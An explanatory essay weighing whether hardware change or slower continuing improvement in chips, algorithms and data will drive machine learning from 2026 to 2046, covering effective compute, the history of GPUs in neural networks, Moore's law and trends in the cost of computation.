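# Will hardware change or slower continuing improvement drive machine learning over the next twenty years?

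## What the question asks and how progress is measured

In machine learning, a program acquires its abilities from examples instead of following rules written by people. Most current systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions that use a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step, using a large body of data, to improve the network's outputs. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so the field has always depended on computing hardware as well as on ideas about how to train. The question is whether fast change in hardware or slower, continuing improvement in chips, algorithms and data will set the pace of progress between 2026 and 2046.

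"Hardware change" in this question can mean three things. It can mean better chips, which do more computation per dollar or watt. It can mean more chips, with developers spending more money to run more of them for longer. Or it can mean a new kind of hardware that computes in a different way and displaces the present kind, as graphics processors displaced ordinary processors in machine learning.

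Spending on AI chips and the performance each dollar buys do not have to move together, and recently they have not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates what buyers of AI chips spent in each quarter since 2023 and how much computing performance they got for it. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, quarterly spending on the chips in its data rose about sevenfold, from roughly $4 billion to $27 billion. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year over about the same period, so hardware change looked fast by the first measure and slow by the second. Then Nvidia's next generation of chips came to dominate the market, and performance per dollar began to double roughly every year.

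Software progress is ambiguous in the same way, since it can come from many small refinements or from a new design that makes the old one obsolete. Continuing improvement can also be fast. A steady yearly gain too small to be called a revolution can compound to a factor of thousands over twenty years. Deciding which source of progress matters more requires a common unit.

### From dollars to effective compute

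The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. For the largest models, it has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

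Price-performance is the computation per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the Nvidia H100 as its reference chip, which cost about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar if the chip runs for a year. Price-performance can improve even when chips become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

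Software progress is the fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. Researchers measure it by picking a level of performance and finding how few FLOP a newer method needs to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and found that by 2018 a newer network could reach it with 1/25 of the compute. People often call this "algorithmic progress", but "software progress" is the safer term because the gains also come from better training data, which an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues may account for most of the gain in language models.

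Effective compute combines all of this. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency that software has gained since some base year. Hernandez and Brown suggest a way to picture it: imagine that someone took the methods of the base year and simply scaled them up, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas, until they matched today's model. The FLOP that this would take are today's effective compute. Money times computation per dollar gives training compute, and training compute times software efficiency gives effective compute, so the growth rates multiply:

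**growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in software efficiency**

Each term is a factor, so a 50% rise counts as 1.5. Spending here includes the cost of running chips for longer. The identity assumes that chips stay in service as long as before and are just as busy.

Suppose a developer buys 1,000 H100s for $30 million and trains a model on them for a year. If we ignore power and networking costs and the time chips sit idle, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the next model, the developer spends twice as much on chips that give 1.5 times the computation per dollar, and its researchers have halved the compute needed for a given result. Training compute triples to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6, to the equivalent of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods. Because the factors multiply, we need to use their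 logarithms, which add, to divide the credit fairly. By this measure, spending and software each supplied about 39% of the growth, and better chips about 23%.

The real figures fit the hardware half of the identity fairly well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute of 5 times a year. The match is partly luck, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend only in 2023.

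Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and multiplying that by their factor of 25 for software gave 7.5-million-fold growth. To split the hardware part, they assumed that chips had improved at the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which gives a factor of 8 over six years. That leaves a factor of nearly 40,000 for more chips and longer runs, compared with 200 for better chips and measured software gains together. They called the estimate speculative and thought that 25 was probably too low.

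Multiplying hardware and software gains together hides a difference in how they spread. A better algorithm raises the output of every chip already in a data centre, and it can spread as fast as people can copy it. A better chip helps only those who buy it, so hardware gains reach the field only as fast as firms replace and add machines. *GATE* includes this difference in its equations.

### What a yearly rate comes to in twenty years

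Growth rates in this field are usually yearly, and it is hard to estimate twenty-year totals from them by eye. Total growth over twenty years is the yearly growth factor raised to the twentieth power. If the source gives a doubling time instead, total growth is 2 raised to the power of twenty divided by the doubling time in years. For example, doubling every two years gives ten doublings, or a 1,024-fold increase.

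| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Factor after twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.3 years | about 470 |
| 37% | 2.2 years | about 540 |
| 41% | 2 years | about 1,000 |
| 49% | 1.7 years | about 2,900 |
| 66% | 1.4 years | about 25,000 |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | about 3.5 billion |

Three of these rows come from a single measurement. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Each year a dollar buys 1.66 times as much performance at the top of that interval and 1.36 times as much at the bottom, a 22% difference that compounds to a factor of 54 over twenty years. The interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to twelve quarters of sales. It doesn't include the chance that the trend itself will change, which is surely the larger risk over twenty years.

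The last row roughly matches a well-known estimate for software. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of slightly less than threefold a year. If efficiency tripled every year for twenty years, someone in 2046 could reproduce one of today's 10²⁶-FLOP models with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in half a minute. That is very hard to believe. *GATE* accordingly caps both hardware and software efficiency, and its gains shrink as they approach the caps. Software estimates are also much less certain than chip estimates. The Epoch AI newsletter essay gives its author's personal 80% range as 2 to 50 times a year. Over twenty years, the low end compounds to about a millionfold gain and the high end to about 10³⁴, which is too large to be a useful forecast.

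Readers can use the table to compare rates and to see what a claim about the next twenty years implies. Judging whether any of the rates will last requires evidence beyond the table.

### Where the measure fails

Effective compute expresses every software gain as a multiple of arithmetic. This works when a new method does what an old one did with fewer operations, but works badly when the old method could not have done it with any realistic amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, a game-playing program from 2013, until it matched AlphaGo, the program that later beat leading human players at Go. They guess that this could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. If the comparison is with brute-force search through all possible moves, the multiplier becomes too large to mean much. Nobody has run these experiments, so the numbers are guesses.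 But critics and defenders of the measure seem to agree that it omits the step that first made a capability possible, because the efficiency record begins only once some system has that capability.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay, disputes the claims of exponential gains in training efficiency, but it separates out some important changes that "efficiency" does not really capture. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Another is multimodality, the ability to handle images or sound as well as text.

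Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, produces the opposite error. DistilBERT, an early case that the Epoch AI newsletter essay describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but it leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Distillation also gives a developer no way to surpass the large model with the same budget. It matters a good deal for who can afford an existing ability, but much less for what the best systems can do.

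Another problem is that the multiplication treats software efficiency as one number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function of scale. If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with C/f(C), and f may be small for small runs and large for large ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same point using a line that relates capability to the logarithm of training compute. If better software only shifts the line, the gain is the same at every scale. If it makes the line steeper, larger runs gain more, and part of what looks like software progress depends on having more chips.

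*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. Capability grows in proportion to A until A reaches T, then stays at T². With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, and raising it further does nothing until T grows too. If real progress works anything like this, there may be no clear answer to whether hardware or software contributed more, because the effect of each depends on the other.

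Training compute also leaves out the computation used when people run a model. A system that works longer on a problem, or tries many solutions and keeps the best, can match one that had more training. *GATE* assumes that ten to a hundred times more computation in running a model can replace ten times more in training, and that this substitution can be repeated only a few times. FLOP/s is a poor guide to hardware for this kind of work, because memory and the links between chips also matter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

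The capability that the calculation holds fixed is nearly always a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, which is not the same as usefulness. Bengio and colleagues point out that many models may have trained on the problems later used to test them, and that automated tests in controlled settings often overstate how much a system helps in real work. Recent trials support them. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges assess whether an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index was released.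 That is still low for a system near the top of the benchmarks, but it shows that usefulness is rising too, at a rate that effective compute does not predict.

The answer for the years to 2046 depends on how far chips can still improve or be replaced by a new kind, how long spending can keep growing, and how much of the software gain would remain without more compute. It also depends on whether AI systems that do research would speed up software progress. The history of other technologies and of earlier twenty-year periods in computing is the best available check on how sudden any of these changes is likely to be.

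## The views and the strongest case for each

Forecasts of machine learning over decades usually rest on one of three beliefs. Some people think that hardware determines how fast the field advances and that ideas follow. Others expect continuing gains from software and specialised chips, but slower and less even gains than computing made in the past. A third group thinks that software will improve faster than hardware once AI systems do the research.

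### Hardware sets the pace

The best-known statement of the hardware view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He claims the main lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a wide margin.

Sutton's argument starts from the falling cost of computation. During a single research project, the available computing power stays about the same, so the quickest way to get better results is to build in what people already know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that a simpler method, hopeless with the computing power available earlier, overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that stop it from using extra computation, so what helped at first later holds the program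 back. He thinks two kinds of method keep improving however much computation they get: search, in which a program tries out many possibilities, and learning.

He supports this with four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search and special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later did better still with even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced their hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with networks that learn what to look for.

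These cases are better evidence of which methods win than of what sets the pace of progress. Search and learning are algorithms, and researchers had to make them work. Sutton says that learning from self-play was important in Go but had little part in the 1997 chess program, so cheaper computation was only part of what changed in those twenty years. He also picked his cases with hindsight, and he lists no general method that researchers scaled up without success. His argument depends on computation getting cheaper, which means better chips, but recently bigger budgets have mattered more. On Epoch AI's estimates of spending and chip performance, they account for about three quarters of the growth in frontier training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

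Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that progress depends both on how much computation researchers can obtain, which is Sutton's focus, and on what kind of computation the available machines do well. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the machines and programming tools of its day, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. An idea that suits them poorly looks like a failure, and researchers may drop it for decades.

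The hardware lottery persists because a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. While Moore's law held, few firms wanted to risk that much on an unusual design, because the next generation of ordinary processors would soon catch up with it. Machine-learning researchers had no influence over these decisions, so they treated hardware as a given and worked around it.

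Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. This procedure works out how each parameter should change during training. In 1989 they combined it with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. By Hooker's count, the field took about three more decades to widely accept deep networks. She blames the delay on the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer. A CPU can carry out almost any instructions, but its data must pass through a single channel to and from memory, and the multiplications in a large network soon overload that channel.

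Some firms built alternatives. Thinking Machines made a highly parallel computer called the Connection Machine in 1985, and went bankrupt after losing its government funding. Most such machines suited logic programming, then the dominant approach to AI, and the few chips designed for neural networks had no consumer market to pay for their development. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". They proposed using GPUs, which people had already bought for other purposes.

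### Why neural networks suit graphics chips

A layer of a neural network computes each output by multiplying every input number by a weight and adding up the results. Each output has its own set of weights, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications for one example. The 1,000 sums are independent, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can work on all of them at once. If the network processes 192 examples together, there are 192,000 independent sums, and the chip can use each weight 192 times after fetching it from memory once. Mathematically, the layer multiplies two matrices, or grids of numbers.

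Video games pose a similar problem. A graphics processing unit (GPU) calculates the colour of every pixel on a screen, usually without needing the result for one pixel to calculate another. Its designers therefore use most of its transistors for arithmetic, whereas a CPU needs many of them to manage complicated instructions and store recent data nearby. A typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock frequency but does about 100 times as many calculations in each cycle. This makes it roughly thirty times faster on work that divides well into simultaneous calculations, but slower on work that does not.

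Neural networks also tolerate imprecise arithmetic, according to Dean (2022) in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*. Many scientific calculations need 32- or 64-bit numbers, but neural networks generally train well with 16 bits, and a trained network can often run with 8 or even 4. Circuits for shorter numbers take up less space, so designers can fit more of them on a chip.

### How the move to graphics chips happened

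Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics card to run a neural network that found text in images. The network judged whether a window of 11 by 11 pixels contained text, and repeated this across the whole image. Graphics cards had no command for running a neural network, so Oh and Jung expressed the calculation as a drawing. They stored the weights as one texture, the kind of picture that a game wraps around an object, and the inputs as another, then had the card draw a rectangle that filled the screen. To colour the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, the card multiplied row *i* of the first texture by column *j* of the second and added up the products, so the finished picture was the product of the two matrices.

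The graphics card ran the neural network about 22 times faster than a CPU. Preparing the textures took almost 90% of the card's time, and the CPU's total time was nearly 200 times what the card spent on arithmetic. The comparison in this early result is weak because Oh and Jung did not name the CPU or describe its code. They also timed only the running of a trained network, not its training. A year later, Steinkraus and colleagues reported a speed-up of just over three times, but their test included training.

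Raina, Madhavan and Ng gave much stronger evidence in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). They trained deep belief networks, an early type of deep network that learns patterns from unlabelled data. The recent examples they listed had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted to train networks with 100 million. On an Nvidia gaming card with 240 cores, training ran 12 to 72 times faster than highly optimised code on CPUs. A network of 100 million parameters that would have taken several weeks to train took about a day.

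They had to do a good deal of software work to get this. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the card took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that was arithmetic. The rest was moving data on and off the card. So they kept the parameters on the card throughout training and reorganised the calculations to suit its cores and memory. Where a network split the work into many small matrices, the gain fell to about tenfold. For another learning method, sparse coding, they designed a parallel algorithm that ran 5 to 15 times faster than earlier methods.

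By then researchers had good reason to look beyond CPUs, because power limits were constraining their clock speeds. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, considered ordinary CPUs too slow to train convolutional networks on large collections of high-resolution images. They adapted these networks to CUDA, the system Nvidia introduced in 2007 to let programmers use its graphics cards for general calculation.

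Researchers could also train large networks without graphics chips (GPUs). In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for three days. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, the GPU counterpart to that work, distinguishes this "scaling out" across machines from "scaling up" with GPUs. Hooker reports that within a year a team had solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

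A result in a 2012 contest won over the field. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large public dataset. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for only 15.3% of the test images, an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. The team split the network between the cards because it did not fit in the memory of one. They also used a new regularisation method to help stop the network from memorising its training examples.

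After that, companies began to design chips for neural networks. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) did 8-bit arithmetic and ran only already-trained networks. Dean, a senior Google executive, says it was 10 to 100 times better than the CPUs and GPUs of its day in both speed and performance per watt. Google later built TPUs for training too, and Nvidia adapted its GPUs to low-precision arithmetic.

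### Cause or permission?

GPUs were designed for video games, which helps the case that hardware caused the rise of neural networks. Chip makers developed these cards when few people found neural networks exciting. If they had developed them in response to progress in neural networks, we could not tell which had caused the other. Backpropagation and convolution had also been around for years before cheap parallel arithmetic arrived and neural networks took over.

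But hardware wasn't enough. Eight years passed between Oh and Jung's experiment and AlexNet. In that time Nvidia made its cards much easier to program, researchers rewrote their algorithms to suit them, and ImageNet provided enough labelled pictures to train a large network. AlexNet's regularisation method mattered as well. The field may not even have needed GPUs, since Google trained a very large network on CPUs in the same year as AlexNet. Without GPUs, deep learning might still have taken off, but later and inside a few companies that could spare a thousand machines.

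GPUs seem to have permitted the 2012 breakthrough by making an approach practical when most of what it needed already existed. This probably brought the breakthrough forward by some years, though how many is a guess. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

Moore's law may also get too much of the credit. As an undergraduate in 1990, Dean thought that training a network on 64 processors instead of one would be enough to solve interesting problems. He now estimates that the field needed about a million times the power of 1990 computers, and says that Moore's law began to provide this around 2008. But Hooker puts the growth in microprocessor performance at about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, a longer period. If both figures are roughly right, the rest of the increase must have come from GPUs, more machines and longer runs.

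Over the next twenty years, a new kind of chip would matter most if it suited a good idea that present chips hold back. Hooker's candidate is the capsule network, a design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would beat ordinary ones if they had suitable chips. Rival approaches also have more to overcome as designers make chips better suited to today's networks. Hooker notes that a chip makes commercial sense only if people will use it for the same purpose for more than about three years, which favours methods that have already succeeded.

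### Gains continue, but slow down

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, give the gradual view in its general form. For fifty years most of the growth in computer performance came from the "Bottom" of computing, where engineers made transistors smaller. Transistors cannot shrink much further, so future gains will have to come from the "Top", meaning software, algorithms and the way designers organise a chip. Smaller transistors helped nearly every program, but improvements at the Top help only the programs they suit, and somebody has to find each one. The paper therefore predicts substantial gains that are "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

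Their best-known example is a four-line Python program that multiplies two matrices. According to Mytton's summary in *Paper notes*, rewriting the program in C, which leaves the computer less work to do as the program runs, made it 47 times faster, and the final version was 62,806 times faster than the original. The programmers reached that speed by dividing the work among the processor's cores and using instructions that operate on several numbers at once.

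Machine learning had already taken most of this 62,806-fold gain. In a separate timing of much the same steps, the best hand-tuned version was only slightly faster than Intel's ready-made library for matrix arithmetic. Neural-network researchers have used such libraries for years, and Raina and colleagues compared their GPU with CPUs running two of them. Returns from tuning were also diminishing. The hand-tuned version reached about 42% of the processor's theoretical peak, so without a different algorithm, further tuning could have made it at most 2.4 times faster. Software gains are also hard to separate from hardware gains, because many of the gains in this example came from programmers using parts of the chip that had been idle.

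The gradual view has an economic side too. At the height of Moore's law, ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, so a specialised chip with twice their speed lost its lead in under two years. At 8% a year, the rate between 2008 and 2013, the same lead lasts nine years. This changes how many chips a firm must make before specialising pays. An economic model of the choice, which allows for the cost of designing the chip, gives these figures:

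| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed when CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed when CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 100 times | about 83,000 | 15,000 |

As more users switch to specialised chips, the market for general-purpose processors loses some of the money that paid for their improvement, so they improve even more slowly. Computing then advances quickly for users with suitable problems and enough demand to justify their own chips, and slowly for everyone else.

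Machine learning plainly benefits from specialised chips, so fragmentation is a good reason to expect slower progress in computing as a whole but a weaker reason to expect it in machine learning. Fragmentation could still slow machine learning within twenty years, because specialised chips need advanced factories as much as CPUs do. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the middle of the 2010s. Few companies are left to share the rising cost of the next generation of factories, and the customers who used to help pay for it are buying fewer new machines.

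Brian Chau applies the gradual view directly to AI in an essay on diminishing returns in machine learning, written after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks the field owes most of its speed to parallelisation, or doing many calculations at once. Moving from CPUs to GPUs and writing low-level code for neural networks each gave a huge gain. He compares the old arrangement to a nuclear power station that lights an enormous torch, which shines on solar panels that supply the public with electricity. Removing the torch saves a vast amount of energy, but you can only remove it once. He therefore expects the gains to follow an S-curve, with slow growth, then a steep rise, then a plateau.

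Chau expected money to limit progress now that the easy savings were gone. He cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, that training a trillion-parameter model on the hardware of the time would cost about $300 million. A ten-trillion-parameter model would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years to train, even on a million chips. From this and his view of algorithms and data, he concluded that AI progress was already slowing or about to slow. He expected the methods behind it to stagnate within ten years. He saw a less than 5% chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at roughly human cost, would arrive by 2043.

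For about a year, slow growth in performance per dollar in Epoch AI's chip data seemed to support Chau. Then Nvidia's next generation of chips ended the lull, training compute kept growing quickly, and AI agents became much better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. His claim that AI was about to slow down was wrong, at least for the first three years. His ten-year period runs until 2033, and it is too early to judge his forecast for 2043. He has a point about money, because rising budgets have driven most of the growth in training compute and can't keep growing at this rate forever.

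I think the weak step in his argument is generalizing from one saving to all of them. Each saving happens once, but engineers have kept finding new ones. After the GPU, they designed chips for neural networks and then used shorter numbers. That doesn't show that they can continue for another twenty years. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a single bit remains.

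### Software speeds up once AI does the research

The third view is that software progress is slow only because people do the research. If AI systems could do the research, they could find better algorithms, which would produce AI systems better at research, and so on. New algorithms can run on existing chips, so this loop would not have to wait for new factories. The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965, and its current defenders include the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. A reader who replied to Chau held a milder version, expecting AI programming assistants to speed up work on algorithms and low-level code over the following five years. The reader admitted to having wrongly predicted a slowdown before.

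### Where the views disagree about the facts

Both sides can accept that GPUs mattered and that algorithms have improved. They disagree about whether hardware can still bring large savings. Supporters of the hardware view expect more advances like the GPU and the TPU, while supporters of the gradual view think engineers have already made the biggest savings. The answer depends partly on the physical limits of chips and the state of the alternatives.

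They also disagree about how long buying more chips can make up for slow improvement in the chips themselves. If budgets stopped growing but chips kept improving at their recent rate, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of the recent fivefold. People who expect fast progress through 2046 must assume that spending will keep rising for much longer or that something else will replace that growth.

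The most important disagreement may be about how much software progress depends on computation. If new algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, or if researchers need huge experiments to find them, then computation matters even more than Sutton's examples show. A shortage of chips would slow software progress, whether the researchers were humans or AIs. If good ideas come from small experiments and work at any scale, software could keep improving after spending levels off, and automating research could make it improve much faster.

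A fourth disagreement is whether new ideas or the hardware to run them usually come first. The history of neural networks gives evidence for both. Backpropagation was known for decades before a suitable chip existed, and the chip then existed for eight years before AlexNet.

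## Three twenty-year spans of computing compared

Earlier periods of the same length provide a check on forecasts for the twenty years to 2046. The cost of a given amount of computation fell about 330-fold between 1965 and 1985 and about 740,000-fold between 1985 and 2005. From 2005 to 2022 it fell only about tenfold on ordinary processors and about seventyfold on graphics chips. Yet machine learning made most of its progress after 2005, when computing was improving more slowly.

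### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. He changed this to every two years in 1975, according to Hennessy and Patterson's standard textbook, *Computer Architecture*. The revised forecast was fairly accurate for a long time. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors (González, *Trends in Processor Architecture*, 2018). The 2010 edition of Hennessy and Patterson gives 1.17 billion for a then-recent Intel processor. That is nearly 19 doublings in 39 years, or one every 2.1 years.

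By 2016 the equivalent Intel processor had 1.75 billion transistors. If the number had doubled every two years, the pace Hennessy and Patterson quote for Moore's law, it would have had 9.4 billion, about five times as many. Their own calculation gives 18.7 billion, about ten times as many, because it doubles the number four times in six years, or once every 18 months. Even the smaller gap is a sharp slowdown, though only in one company's ordinary processors.

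Moore's law covers only the number of transistors. Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard described in 1974, explains why smaller transistors also used to make chips faster without making them hotter. Hennessy (2020) gives the power a chip uses as:

**power = frequency × capacitance × voltage²**

Capacitance is the amount of electric charge that a transistor and its wiring hold for each volt. If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30% smaller, it takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Capacitance and voltage both fall by 30%, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power is proportional to switching speed times capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7², or about half what it was. The chip therefore uses the same total power with twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster.

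This stopped working around 2004 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage without making the circuits unreliable. If the voltage stays the same in the example, the smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one. The chip has twice as many transistors, so its power doubles with each generation. Nearly all that power turns into heat, and cooling a processor with anything except air was expensive, as the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* explains. Chip makers could still shrink transistors, so Moore's law continued, but they had to stop raising the clock frequency.

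Few people in the industry seem to have expected this. According to ImperialViolet's *Letter to 20 years ago* (2020), a programmer's blog post, Intel was promising in 2000 that 10 GHz chips would arrive within a few years. Twenty years later, 3.5 GHz was typical.

In 2004 Intel cancelled its fastest single-processor projects and joined other makers in putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work has to happen one step after another, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times faster.

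### The speed of a single processor

"Performance" traditionally meant how fast a computer could work through a single sequence of instructions, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Hennessy and Patterson estimate that it grew about 25% a year during the first 25 years of electronic computers. The microprocessor raised that to about 35% in the late 1970s. From 1986 to 2003 growth averaged 52% a year, the fastest in the industry's history. In the sixth edition of their textbook, they expected processors to take 20 years to double in speed, or about 3.5% a year.

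Even the fastest period depended on better processor designs as well as smaller transistors. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that better manufacturing and circuits alone would have improved performance by 35% a year between 1986 and 2003, or about 160-fold over the 17 years. The actual gain was about 1,200-fold. The remaining factor of 7.5 came from designs that used simpler instructions, carried out several at once and kept recent data close by. On a logarithmic scale, design supplied a little over a quarter of the improvement.

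Processor speed grew by 25% a year until 1978 and 35% a year afterwards, so a processor in 1985 was about 150 times as fast as one in 1965. Speed increased at least 1,200-fold between 1985 and 2005. The total since 2005 is less certain because growth slowed in stages. Over twenty years, speed would double at Hennessy and Patterson's final rate and increase nearly fivefold at the 8% annual rate seen between 2008 and 2013. The actual increase is probably less than tenfold.

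### The cost of computation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of the cost of computation. It measures speed relative to a person with pencil and paper, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Nordhaus collected the price and speed of 253 devices, from early calculators to modern PCs, and calculated the cost of computation on each, including interest, wear and running costs. Computation became about seven trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of that happened after the mid-1940s.

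Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which differ considerably from ordinary percentages when change is fast. Converted to ordinary percentages, his estimates show the cost of computing falling 30% a year from 1965 to 1975, 19% a year from 1975 to 1985, 52% a year from 1985 to 1995, and 46% a year after that. He could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

Cost improved about 600 times more than single-processor speed between 1985 and 2005. The two figures come from different tests, but much of the gap probably came from cheap, mass-produced microprocessors replacing expensive machines. Hennessy and Patterson give an example from a slightly later period: a phone costing less than $500 could match the world's fastest computer of 1993, which cost $50 million.

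The weakness of Nordhaus's series is that it joins several tests together, because no single test works for both an adding machine and a PC. The earliest measures the time needed for addition, and the latest are modern collections of test programs. As a check, he had a PC do 1 trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this direct test and 410 billion times as fast on his combined index, so joining the tests seems to have introduced little error. The choice of modern test matters more. An alternative set of PC tests showed slower progress between 1992 and 2002. If the same difference applied for twenty years, it would reduce the total improvement from 1985 to 2005 about sevenfold, but that period would still be far ahead of the other two.

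### The slowdown after 2005

Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, checked whether computing was still getting cheaper at its usual rate, as many AI forecasts assumed. She used the theoretical performance of GPUs and a public collection of processor test results. The amount of computation a dollar could buy had been growing tenfold about every four years, or 78% a year, but in her data this had slowed to tenfold about every twelve years, or 21% a year.

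Grace called the data "a real mess" and was tentative about her conclusion. Her sources contradicted each other, and errors that hardly matter over a century can hide several years of recent progress. The earlier rate is uncertain too. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* also gives a tenfold improvement every four years for the 1980s and 1990s, but it relies on an older version of Nordhaus's work. His 2007 estimates imply a tenfold improvement about every eleven years in the decade to 1985 and about every three years in the decade after.

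More generally, series like these depend on the prices and quality measures used to build them. List prices can differ from what buyers pay, and a price index that misses improvements in quality understates progress. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tested this by extending Nordhaus's approach to 2022. Between 2005 and 2015, the official American price index for semiconductors fell about 5% a year, but the cost of computation on ordinary processors fell about 19% a year. They also cite an index based on the number of transistors sold, which shows a smaller boom in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown afterwards.

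Poor measurement therefore explains part of the apparent slowdown, but not after 2015. Coyle and Hampton's average and the official index both fell only about 3% a year between 2015 and 2022. Coyle and Hampton's data also have problems, since some prices came from online shops and others from volunteers, and the performance tests covered mainly servers. But their GPU figures agree with Grace's. Performance per dollar grew 39% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21% a year from 2015 to 2022, the same rate she had found in 2017.

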